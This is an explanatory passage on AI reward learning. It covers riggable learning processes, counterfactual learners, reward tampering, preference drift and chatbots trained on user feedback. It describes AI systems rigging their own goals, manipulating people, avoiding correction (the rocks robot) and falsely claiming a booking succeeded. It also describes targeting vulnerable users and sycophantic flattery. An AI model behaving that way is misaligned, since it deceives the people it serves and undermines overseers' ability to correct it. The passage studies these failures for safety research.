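The process is unriggable if the average reward function that the learner can expect to end up with,

Σ *P*(*h* | *g*, π) · Σ *P*(*R* | *h*) · *R*,

is the same for every policy π. Here *g* is the record so far, and the condition has to hold at every such point. If it fails anywhere, the process is riggable.

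Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If we substitute the first formula into the second, π appears only in

Σ *P*(*h* | *g*, π) · *P*(*μ* | *h*),

which is the belief about *μ* that the learner expects to have at the end. If the learner updates properly, this equals its present belief, *P*(*μ* | *g*), whatever it plans to do, which is the principle that Dewey relied on. The average reward function is therefore Σ *P*(*μ* | *g*) · Σ *P*(*R* | *μ*) · *R*, which doesn't depend on π.

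A process can look like ordinary updating without obeying this principle. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, describes an agent that will see a tossed coin in an hour. The agent gives heads a probability of 50 per cent and plans to believe whatever it last sees. If it can turn the coin over, it can make sure it ends up believing the answer is heads.

### A partial converse

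An unriggable process may be influenceable, as the middle case shows. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that there is always an uninfluenceable process that gives every observation the same probability and has the same average reward function after every complete record. This second process may need a larger set of possible worlds.

The two processes lead to the same behaviour because only the average matters once the learner has nothing more to find out, as *Probabilities weights sums pretty much the same for reward* explains.

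For the middle case, write *B* for the banker's reward function and *D* for the doctor's. The paper gives this replacement:

| What the parents would say | Reward function in that world |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5*B* − 0.5*D* |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5*D* − 0.5*B* |
| One of each | 0.5*B* + 0.5*D* |

If the child hears "banker" from the mother, the first and third rows are equally likely, and their average is *B*. So the child behaves as if they were learning a fact, but a strange one. Even if both parents recommend banking, the child's goal would count success in medicine as a loss, which neither parent suggested.

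*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a simpler replacement with two possible worlds. In one, the child hears "banker" whichever parent they ask, and in the other they always hear "doctor". The probabilities match those in the middle case, but the post notes that only the replacement is stable if the child gets extra information. In the middle case, a child who finds out that the father will say "doctor" can ask the mother instead and still have an even chance of becoming a banker. In the replacement, the mother would also say "doctor", so the child would become a doctor whichever parent they asked.

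### What an unriggable process still allows

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show how badly an unriggable process can go wrong. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent's reward function rewards a win for its own side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Whether or not it swaps them, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The definition of unriggable fixes how likely each reward function is overall, but not which side the agent plays when it has that reward function.

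Being unriggable doesn't force an agent to wait for an answer either. *Rigged reward learning* describes a robot that expects a person to choose in an hour between tidying and cooking, with each equally likely. If the robot picks one at random now, the odds stay equal and it gains an hour of work, but it will do the wrong job half the time.

### Giving up reward for certain

Riggable processes have another problem. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career the child adopts.

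| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the banker's reward function | 9 | 10 |
| Score by the doctor's reward function | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better according to both reward functions. But the child asks the mother, because doing so leads to adopting the banker's reward function and scoring 9, while asking the father leads to adopting the doctor's and scoring 1.

A policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if another policy is guaranteed to do better by every reward function that the process could produce. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy do it. A relabelling *σ* replaces each reward function with another but doesn't change when the learner adopts it. It also has to preserve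 averages:

*σ*((1 − *q*)*R* + *qR*′) = (1 − *q*)*σ*(*R*) + *qσ*(*R*′).

The proof starts with two actions that lead to different average reward functions. It replaces the reward functions with ones that all score one action exactly 1 below the other, but the reward function that results from the worse action gives higher scores overall, as in the table.

Under the theorem, a riggable process need not sacrifice reward with its existing reward functions. Without the extra penalty, asking either parent earns the same reward under each reward function, so the child loses nothing by asking the mother. But if other goals replaced banking and medicine, the same rule could lead the child to an option that is worse by every one of those goals.

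A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes a more disturbing version. An agent can either offer a person heroin or give it to them without asking. If it gives them the drug, it sees their ecstasy and adopts a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and the agent adopts one that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Asking scores higher under both functions, but the agent judges each action by the function it would adopt after taking it. Giving therefore scores 5 and asking scores 1, so the agent gives them the drug. The commenter finds it odd that the agent knows in advance how each action will change its goal.

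A small change in what a system can do may make its learning process riggable. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot gets a reward for admitting users to the secret part of a forum if they know the password. This works if the bot can only ask users for the password, but a bot that can also write them other messages can tell them the password and collect its reward when they repeat it.

### The example as an experiment

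Armstrong and colleagues also built the parent example as a grid of twelve squares. A robot starts one step from the father and two from the mother, with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. The banker's reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor's gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The robot's goal is an even mix of the two careers until it visits a parent, and it then adopts that parent's answer.

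They compared this robot with a "counterfactual" robot, whose goal is whatever it would have learned if it had gone straight to the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct, so the "true" scores below measure success according to her answer.

| What the robot expects | What the ordinary robot does | Its score by its own goal | Its true score | Counterfactual robot's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
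| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary robot takes a detour to hear an answer it already expects, because it can't adopt the banker's reward function until the mother answers. The counterfactual robot goes straight to the money. The detour reduces the reward by 0.4 under either reward function.

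The ordinary robot in the second row avoids asking. This earns it 4.9 under its mixed goal (half of 10, minus the penalty for one turn). If it asked the father first, it would have to pursue medicine, which would be worth only 0.7. Both parents would tell it to become a doctor, so its choice is wrong whichever of them we trust.

The third row depends much more on which parent's answer we count as correct. The ordinary robot asks the father because he is closer. By the mother's answer, it averages 5.2 when the parents agree and −0.3 when they disagree, or 2.45 overall. If we counted the father's answer as correct instead, the ordinary robot would score 5.2 and the counterfactual robot only 2.25. So this row shows only that the counterfactual robot keeps to the parent its designers chose, not that it is better at finding out what a child should do.

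The results show that an ordinary trial-and-error algorithm can arrive at these failures without anyone programming it to avoid questions. But the researchers designed this small world so that the failures could occur, and the results don't show how often they would occur in a practical system.

### Learning what somebody would have said

The counterfactual robot illustrates a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what the envelope contained then. If we tell it to use whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own reward function. But we could instead tell it to use what the envelope would have contained an hour from now if we had never switched the agent on. It could still put its own message in the envelope, but this would reveal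 nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

To apply this to a learning process *P*(*R* | *h*), designers choose a fixed default policy *d*. In each possible world *μ*, they set

*P*(*R* | *μ*) = Σ *P*(*h* | *d*, *μ*) · *P*(*R* | *h*),

where the sum runs over complete records. In other words, they imagine the default policy running in that world and use whatever reward function the learner would have adopted. The learner's real actions don't appear in the formula. The method belongs to a wider family that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe. One of the family's aims is to let an event determine an agent's rewards without giving the agent a motive to manipulate that event.

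The default policy has to lead people to give useful feedback. Suppose a booking system's default policy is to book nothing, and it then books a crowded train that the person complains about. The person wouldn't have complained if the system had booked nothing, so the system may disregard the complaint. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) recognise in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a counterfactual learner can ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the default policy.

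The learner also has to predict events that never happen. Everitt and colleagues argue that it can learn to do so if people's feedback has stable causes that work the same way under both policies, although the calculation may take a lot of computation. A learner that can't change its target may still take extreme steps to find out what the target is, such as forcibly interrogating a person about their preferences.

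### Other ways to prevent reward tampering

Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that determines its reward. The agent can tamper with the reward function itself, including the feedback that trains it, or with the information that the reward function receives, as when a self-driving car makes its satellite receiver report the wrong position. Choosing a convenient parent is closer to tampering with feedback. *Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms* shows how to translate between the two papers' models.

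Everitt and colleagues ask when tampering is an instrumental goal, meaning a way for the agent to get more reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which an agent's best policy is to rewire its reward signal because this gives it more reward than it could ever get legitimately.

In Everitt and colleagues' main example, a robot should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function rewards rocks instead. A user corrects the mistake if the robot walks past them. The robot can also step on squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

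| How the agent evaluates its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward function is in place at each moment | sets both rewards to +1 and collects both |
| By its present reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behaviour | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, as if it would never change | lets the user correct it, then collects diamonds |
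| By the intended reward function, using the user's correction as evidence | goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
| By the reward function it would have had if it had gone to the user and stayed there | collects diamonds |

The second design keeps the mistake because a correction would make the robot work against its present goal. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an earlier paper by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter found that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent judges the future by its current utility function. Such an agent can still preserve a goal that people want to correct, as in the rocks example.

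The third design has no reason to prevent or cause corrections, which makes it the easiest to correct. But it doesn't plan to learn. In the parent example, its goal would start as an even mix of the two careers, and it would go straight to the money because asking a parent wouldn't help with that goal.

The last two designs are both uninfluenceable, but they require someone to specify different things. The fourth needs a response model that links the user's corrections to the intended reward function. The agent can't learn this link from its data because it never observes the intended reward, and the usual models of people as slightly noisy don't describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. The counterfactual design avoids this problem but needs a default policy.

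These results assume that an agent's reward function, or the feedback that determines it, affects the world only through what the agent does. If people can see a robot's goals, the robot might have a reason to change those goals, for instance to persuade them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumptions will often hold only partly.

### Whether the need for definitions has only moved

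A process can be uninfluenceable and still learn the wrong thing. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a hypothetical AI that must find out whether people prefer cake or death, and meets two guards, one of whom always lies. If it asks a guard at random and believes the answer, the process is uninfluenceable, but the answer is wrong half the time. The AI could avoid this error by first working out which guard is truthful, but that makes the process riggable. If death is easier to arrange and the truthful guard is likely to say "cake", the AI can stop its investigation early or force the guard to say "death". The counterfactual remedy is to use what the truthful guard would have said if the AI had asked immediately.

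An uninfluenceable process also doesn't limit what a learner may do to people to reach its goal. A comment on the same post describes a learner whose reward function is fixed from the start and measures how much a person smiles. The learner can't influence which reward function it has, but it has a strong incentive to drug the person.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the learner can affect what people notice and therefore whether they modify the process. Preventing rigging would then almost certainly mean giving up such modifications. This is a serious drawback, because designers often discover that a goal is wrong only when they see a system pursue it. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an agent uses an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will ever replace it. Under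 their assumptions, the agent has no reason to resist if people do replace the process.

Armstrong and colleagues also concede that someone may have to define "asking" and "parent" before the child can use the rule. This replaces the problem of defining a good career with that of defining a parent's answer, which the counterfactual method makes easier. In its formula, the rule *P*(*R* | *h*) matters only for records that the default policy could produce. Suppose the rule counts any message from the mother's phone as her answer. An ordinary learner could take her phone and send the message itself, but a counterfactual learner would gain nothing by doing so, because the default policy would not have sent it. The definition of "asking" therefore has to work in the situations that the default policy leads to, but not in every situation that a capable learner could create.

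The adopted goal has no such protection, because the learner uses it to judge its real actions. If the doctor's reward function rewards having a medical degree, the learner may buy a fake one. Someone still has to specify what counts as success, or the learner has to infer it from feedback, which raises all the difficulties described in the earlier sections.

The method also doesn't establish that a parent's answer is a good guide to what the child should do. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* makes a similar point about learning from people's behaviour, which requires essentially the assumptions about bias that Armstrong and Mindermann called for. Someone also has to specify what distinguishes the person from a version of them whose brain somebody has altered.

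So the counterfactual method moves the choice of evaluator from the learner, whose reward depends on the answer, to the designers, who still have to choose well. If the mother recommends banking because she is wrong about what doctors do, a counterfactual learner can predict her answer perfectly and still adopt her mistake.

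## Preferences that change under the system's influence

The parents in the previous section had opinions that didn't depend on the child. But a system that deals with the same person every day may change what that person wants. For example, a booking system that puts someone on night trains for a year might change how they prefer to travel.

Two things can then go wrong. The learner may be unable to find out what the person wanted before, because their present choices reflect the year of night trains. Old booking records could solve that problem. It may also be unclear which preference the learner should serve, even if it knows everything about the person's tastes, including that they disliked night trains last year and like them now. This change is different from a reversal caused by the form of the question, since the person may give the same answer now however we ask.

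### Evidence that people shift

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two groups had a writing assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the suggestions present social media as good for society in one of these groups and bad in the other. Both the texts and people's answers to a later survey shifted towards the view in the suggestions.

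The researchers deliberately made the assistant's bias strong. In early trials, the language model's suggestions tended to agree with writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. They also picked a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can shift opinions, but not how much ordinary assistants do so. Participants took the survey after a single writing task, so the experiment can't show whether the shift lasts or grows with use. Some may also have changed their minds because the suggestions contained good arguments.

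Other studies cover more people or longer use. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw altered the emotions they expressed. Very small effects can be detectable in a sample of that size, and people can express different emotions without wanting different things. The paper also cites a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election became less polarised and reported greater well-being. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent work in which help from language models changed the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people wrote.

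These studies are good evidence that systems can influence people, but they are less informative about what happens when a system repeatedly learns from the people it has influenced.

### A generator and its user change together

Wei and colleagues model this process mathematically. In each round, a generator produces *K* outputs and a user picks one. The developers retrain the generator on many such picks, and the user's taste then drifts towards what the new generator produces.

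The user's taste is a list of numbers *w*, and each output *x* has a list of features *φ*(*x*). The output's value to the user is *w* · *φ*(*x*), which is high when the features match the taste. The chance of picking an output is proportional to exp(*τ* · value), where *τ* measures how decisive the user is. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If *pₜ*(*x*) is the share of *x* among the generator's outputs in round *t*, its next share is

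*pₜ*₊₁(*x*) = (1 − *η*) · *p*ᵣₑ(*x*) + *η* · *pₜ*(*x*) · *Hₜ*(*x*).

Here *Hₜ*(*x*) is the share of *x* among the user's picks divided by its share among the outputs. The number *η* is the fraction of training data that comes from those picks, and the rest comes from a fixed reference collection in which *x* has the share *p*ᵣₑ(*x*). The user's taste then becomes

*wₜ*₊₁ = (1 − *β*) · *wₜ* + *β* · (average features of the new outputs),

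where *β* is the speed of the drift. The model also keeps the length of *w* from exceeding 1.

Suppose a generator makes cheerful songs, with feature +1, and sad songs, with feature −1. The user starts with a taste of 0, meaning no preference between them, and chooses between two songs at a time. There are no reference data, *τ* is 2 and *β* is 0.5.

If 60 per cent of the songs are cheerful, 36 per cent of pairs contain two cheerful songs and 48 per cent are mixed. An indifferent user picks the cheerful song from half of the mixed pairs, so the share of cheerful songs among the picks is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the first retraining leaves the generator unchanged. But its songs are cheerful on average, with a mean feature of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and this moves the user's taste to 0.1. In the next round, the user picks the cheerful song from 60 per cent of mixed pairs, and the share of cheerful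 songs among the picks rises to 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.60 = 0.65.

| After round | Cheerful songs, starting at 60:40 | User's taste | User picks cheerful over sad | Cheerful songs, starting at 40:60 | User's taste | User picks cheerful over sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 50% | 40% | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.10 | 60% | 40% | −0.10 | 40% |
| 2 | 65% | 0.20 | 69% | 35% | −0.20 | 31% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.33 | 79% | 27% | −0.33 | 21% |

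After three rounds, the same person prefers cheerful songs in one case and sad songs in the other, only because the generator started with a different mix. After six rounds, 99 per cent of the songs are of the favoured kind.

Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, every item has an equilibrium in which the generator produces only that item and the user's taste matches it. If no other item has the same features, the system converges to this equilibrium from any starting point close enough to it. They call this winner lock-in. With the settings above, the guarantee covers cheerful songs only if they already make up more than 98 per cent of the output and the user's taste for them is at least 0.5. But in this example lock-in also happens from 60:40, because once the user leans towards cheerful songs, they pick them from most mixed pairs, so the songs' share of the output rises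 every round and the user's leaning grows stronger.

### When reference data prevent lock-in

Reference data can pull the generator back towards a fixed mix. Wei and colleagues prove that there is a single equilibrium, which the system reaches from every starting point, if

*η* · (*L*₁ + 2*L*₂) < 1,

where *L*₁ = 2 exp(2*τ*) · (2 + exp(2*τ*)) and *L*₂ = 2*τ* exp(4*τ*). These two numbers limit how strongly the picks can respond to a change in the generator and in the user's taste.

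The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Since *L*₁ is always more than 6, the condition requires reference data to make up more than five-sixths of the training set, however indecisive the user is. With *τ* at 2, it allows fewer than one training example in 30,000 to come from the user. In the song example, solving the two equations shows that an even mix of reference songs prevents lock-in if those songs make up at least half of the data. If they make up only a fifth, the generator still settles at about 88:12 or 12:88, depending on where it started.

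Wei and colleagues also retrained an image generator for 20 rounds with a simulated user. Without reference data, a user who liked aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplane images from about 10 to over 95 per cent, and a user who liked cats had the same effect on cat images. The user's taste moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the generator's output in each round, so these runs mostly show a generator amplifying a taste the user already had. When 90 per cent of the training images came from an even mix of ten classes, the output stayed close to even for both users, although the settings were far from meeting the theorem's condition.

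Even when there is a single equilibrium, the system may not have learned what the user originally wanted. With enough reference songs, evenly split between sad and cheerful, a user who strongly preferred sad songs and one who preferred cheerful songs both end up indifferent. If 70 per cent of the reference songs were cheerful, both would end up preferring cheerful songs. Wei and colleagues give a method for choosing the cheapest reference data that keep certain kinds of output above a minimum share, but someone has to decide which kinds to protect. In their model, this decision also affects what users come to like.

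### Recovering what people wanted before

A learner that starts after the sixth round sees a person pick cheerful songs about 97 per cent of the time, but can't tell from this whether they always liked such songs. It also learns less from each pair than it would have at the start, because only 1.7 per cent of pairs now contain one song of each kind, compared with 48 per cent in the first round.

If the learner knows *β* and has a record of the generator's output, it can run the drift equation backwards to recover the original taste. But with *β* at 0.5, each step backwards doubles any error, so an error of 0.01 in the estimate of the present taste becomes 0.64 after six steps. If *β* were 1, each round would erase the previous taste, and the learner would need choices from before the influence, or other evidence about that time, to recover the original.

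Researchers call predictions performative when they change what they predict. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a model that a developer repeatedly retrains on a sample of people who react to it. They ask how well the model would work for the original population. If up to *m* of the *n* people in the sample change in each round, the extra error after *T* rounds of training is, with high probability, at most

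(sampling terms) + *C* · (*g*ᵀ⁻¹ − 1)/(*g* − 1) · (*m*/*n*)^(1/*q*).

The sampling terms shrink as the sample grows. *C* is a constant, *g* measures how strongly reactions build up from round to round, and *q* depends on how we measure the distance between two populations. If 3 per cent of people react, a larger sample doesn't reduce the last term, because *m* grows with *n*. When *g* is above 1, the last term grows exponentially with the number of rounds. This term is zero for a model trained once, before anyone has reacted.

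Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. Their results are upper limits on error, so the guarantees get weaker as more people react, but learning does not necessarily get worse. They suggest keeping the first model, which has the best guarantee, and using the later data to estimate how many people react.

Records of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012 illustrate a related limit. Within 14 days, the records of 1,816 of them (3 per cent) had changed. If we treat these changes as reactions to a prediction of long-term unemployment, the model's error in the original population could exceed its error in the sample by up to 0.30, of which 0.29 comes from the reactions and 0.01 from the limited size of the sample. For comparison, predicting a 50 per cent chance for everyone gives an error of 0.69. Actual reactions could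 be smaller, because people's records also change for other reasons.

Repeated retraining can settle without returning to what people wanted before. Suppose people would want sad songs 20 per cent of the time if a system played none, and each percentage point it plays adds half a point to that figure. A system repeatedly retrained to match the latest demand would play 20 per cent, then 30, then 35, and approach 40. At 40 per cent, demand matches what it plays, so further retraining changes nothing. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies such "performative stable" points, which repeated retraining reaches if people's reactions are weak enough.

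They also show that errors carry over from one round to the next. If the system overestimates demand by 4 points, it plays too many sad songs and raises the next round's demand by 2 points. An estimate from that round can match present demand exactly and still be 2 points above what demand would have been without the error. In this example, a 95 per cent confidence interval that ignores inherited errors would eventually contain the stable value only about 91 per cent of the time. If each point of overestimation raised the next round's demand by 0.9 points instead of 0.5, the interval would contain it only about 61 per cent of the time.

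### Whether the earlier or later preference should count

Even a learner that has solved all these problems, and knows exactly how a person's preferences have changed and will change, may not know what to do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction could also learn to soothe her worries about her health until she was content to eat badly, which would have horrified her when she made the first request.

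In one framework, the person has a changeable state *θ*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function *R*_θ. The system's actions affect both the outside world and *θ*. If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the system can follow it. Otherwise, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which reward functions count.

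For example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now rates being shown one at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. If we add up his ratings as he gives them, three recommendations total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes this total and plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence could seem desirable if the numbers instead described Bob dreading the opera and coming to love it. So the numbers alone can't determine whether the system should serve Bob's current preferences or his later ones.

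Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If he became one, he would hate it. A system that serves only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would receive a reward of −10 per step under his new reward function.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system might have.

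| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each moment | the system makes people easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | the person at the end | earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | the system resists later changes of mind, and may still make the poet miserable |
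| Natural shifts | the person as they would have become without the system | the system can't aim for better preferences than those, and may still push the poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each moment, but the system must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | the person now, one step ahead | clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
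| Privileged reward | one version of the person that someone has chosen | someone has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | every version that the person could become | often only inaction is allowed |

Under the initial-reward objective, a system gains nothing by creating new preferences, because the objective ignores them, but it can gain by restoring old ones. It would leave Bob alone if he started as a sceptic, but if he started as a believer and then had doubts, it would convert him again. The natural-shifts objective avoids some of this by allowing for how people would change anyway. However, the poet's ambition would have lasted without the system, so the objective still favours pushing him.

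Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. Under the real-time objective, it removes the reason to convert Bob, because his first rating is negative. But clickbait gets an immediate click and damages the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues also consider simple cases in which a person can change only once, and permanently. They prove that a system that maximises real-time reward will change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average rating after the change would be higher than any they would give without it.

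Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. A language tutor could pass if a student valued fluency both before and after the lessons. Bob's system can't show him any conspiracy theories, because the sceptical Bob objects. That is reassuring, but the same rule would stop anyone from taking the opera-hater to the opera, because one version's objection blocks a change even if all the others would welcome it.

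### Limiting influence against a baseline

Kanwal and Tran argue that systems will inevitably influence people, and propose limiting the amount. They compare a person's average preferences under the system with their average preferences under a baseline policy. If Δₜ is the distance between the two at time *t*, the system has to satisfy

Σ Δₜ ≤ *B* and Δₜ ≤ *δ* at every step,

where *B* is a budget for the total and *δ* is the largest gap allowed at any one time. They present this as a sketch and leave the distance measure, both limits and the baseline for others to choose.

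Whether a system passes can depend on the choice of baseline. In the song example that started at 60:40, the user's taste was 0.10, 0.20 and 0.33 after the three rounds. If the baseline is a life without the generator, the user's taste would have stayed at 0, and the differences add up to 0.63. If the baseline is a radio station that always plays 60 per cent cheerful songs, their taste would have been 0.10, 0.15 and 0.175, and the differences add up to 0.20. With a budget of 0.5, the generator fails against the first baseline and passes against the second.

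The proposal also misses some influence whatever the budget, because it compares only averages. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the generator starts at 60:40 or 40:60. The user's average taste across the two outcomes is zero in every round, as it would be without the generator, so the measured influence is zero. Yet the user will certainly end up with a strong preference they didn't have before. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, this would count as influence, because the definition compares the probabilities of every course the person's preferences could take. As with the parents who were equally likely to disagree either way, the system can affect the result without changing the average.

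Minimal intervention is a natural baseline for a shopping assistant, but Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be a better one for educational software. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's present course is harmful, as in addiction. A tight limit would then prevent a system from helping the person change. Someone choosing a different baseline has to judge which changes would be improvements, a judgement the limit seemed to avoid.

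Kanwal and Tran combine this limit with other constraints. One is that the person, looking back at the end, shouldn't wish that things had gone differently. Converting Bob would meet this constraint, because Bob the believer would be satisfied with what happened. Another is that a system mustn't increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, this rules out converting Bob without needing a baseline. It doesn't rule out changing someone's taste in songs, because coming to prefer sad ones isn't a factual error.

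## Language models trained on their users' reactions

Several of the problems in earlier sections can occur together in a chatbot. Users rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer uses the ratings to train the next version, whose answers users then rate. The learner therefore writes the answers that people judge. It often has information about the person judging, and it may have done things that the person can't see.

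If a language model trained on its users' reactions learns to behave badly, the remedy depends on the cause. The users' clicks may be compatible with several accounts of what people value, in which case more clicks won't help. The developer may have the wrong model of how people respond, for example by assuming that they click thumbs-up only when an answer is good for them. Or the developer may be optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim, despite evidence that it is a poor one.

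### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this loop in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. In each round, they trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones. They repeated this with each new version until ratings stopped rising. Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels on individual answers, so it doesn't need comparisons between two answers to the same question.

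| Situation | What simulated users reward | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | support for doing it | encourage them |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the failure | news that the booking succeeded | claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | the later conversation, if they try it and enjoy it | leave out the risks |
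| A user asks a political question | agreement | agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original chatbot tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave bad advice in the third situation, but otherwise behaved well. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The same pattern appeared in larger models from another family, Gemma-2.

In these runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for uses like therapy. So Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded bad behaviour. The chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice.

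Training on users' reactions can reward a chatbot for targeting these users even when they are a small minority. Suppose 98 users in 100 reward a warning about drugs and the other two reward encouragement. A chatbot that always warns pleases 98 users, while one that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it rewards pleases all 100. If the smaller group were smaller still, the gain from targeting it would shrink but not disappear.

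In the simulation, the chatbot could distinguish the groups using background information that portrayed some users as gullible or dependent and others as independent. The researchers report that the effect occurs even when this information doesn't describe anyone as gullible. They also point out that paid evaluators are harder to target, because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

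### Remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues added standard safety data to the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. But it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, so it could make a harmful system look safer.

They also had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every task. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

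Ordinary tests didn't reliably reveal the problem either. Training often had no effect on the chatbot's scores for toxic language or sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). When only 2 per cent of users rewarded bad advice, the scores were no different from the original chatbot's. A test of ordinary questions is unlikely to include the cues that set off the behaviour.

### What simulated users can show

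These results show that a fairly simple training method can teach a chatbot to find and exploit users who reward bad answers, if such users exist and the chatbot can recognise them. They don't show how many real people react this way. In the third situation, users who choose the harmful action always have a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. The researchers also couldn't test long-term manipulation properly, because training became unstable with conversations of up to ten steps. Wen and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence from real people, who approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, but they were judging answers rather than asking for help.

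A simulated user also has no values beyond the instructions that determine its ratings, so there is no hidden reward function for the chatbot to recover. The experiment mostly shows what happens when a chatbot optimises a poor proxy. The researchers knew that the ratings favoured harmful advice, and the chatbot was not trained to infer what would be good for anyone.

The booking task also involves non-identification, because users give the same thumbs-up whether they have a ticket or wrongly believe they do. Immediate ratings therefore can't distinguish a real booking from a convincing lie. In the therapy task, by contrast, an outside reader can see that the advice is harmful, and the mistake is to treat the user's approval as proof that it was good.

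### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-known case with real users, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

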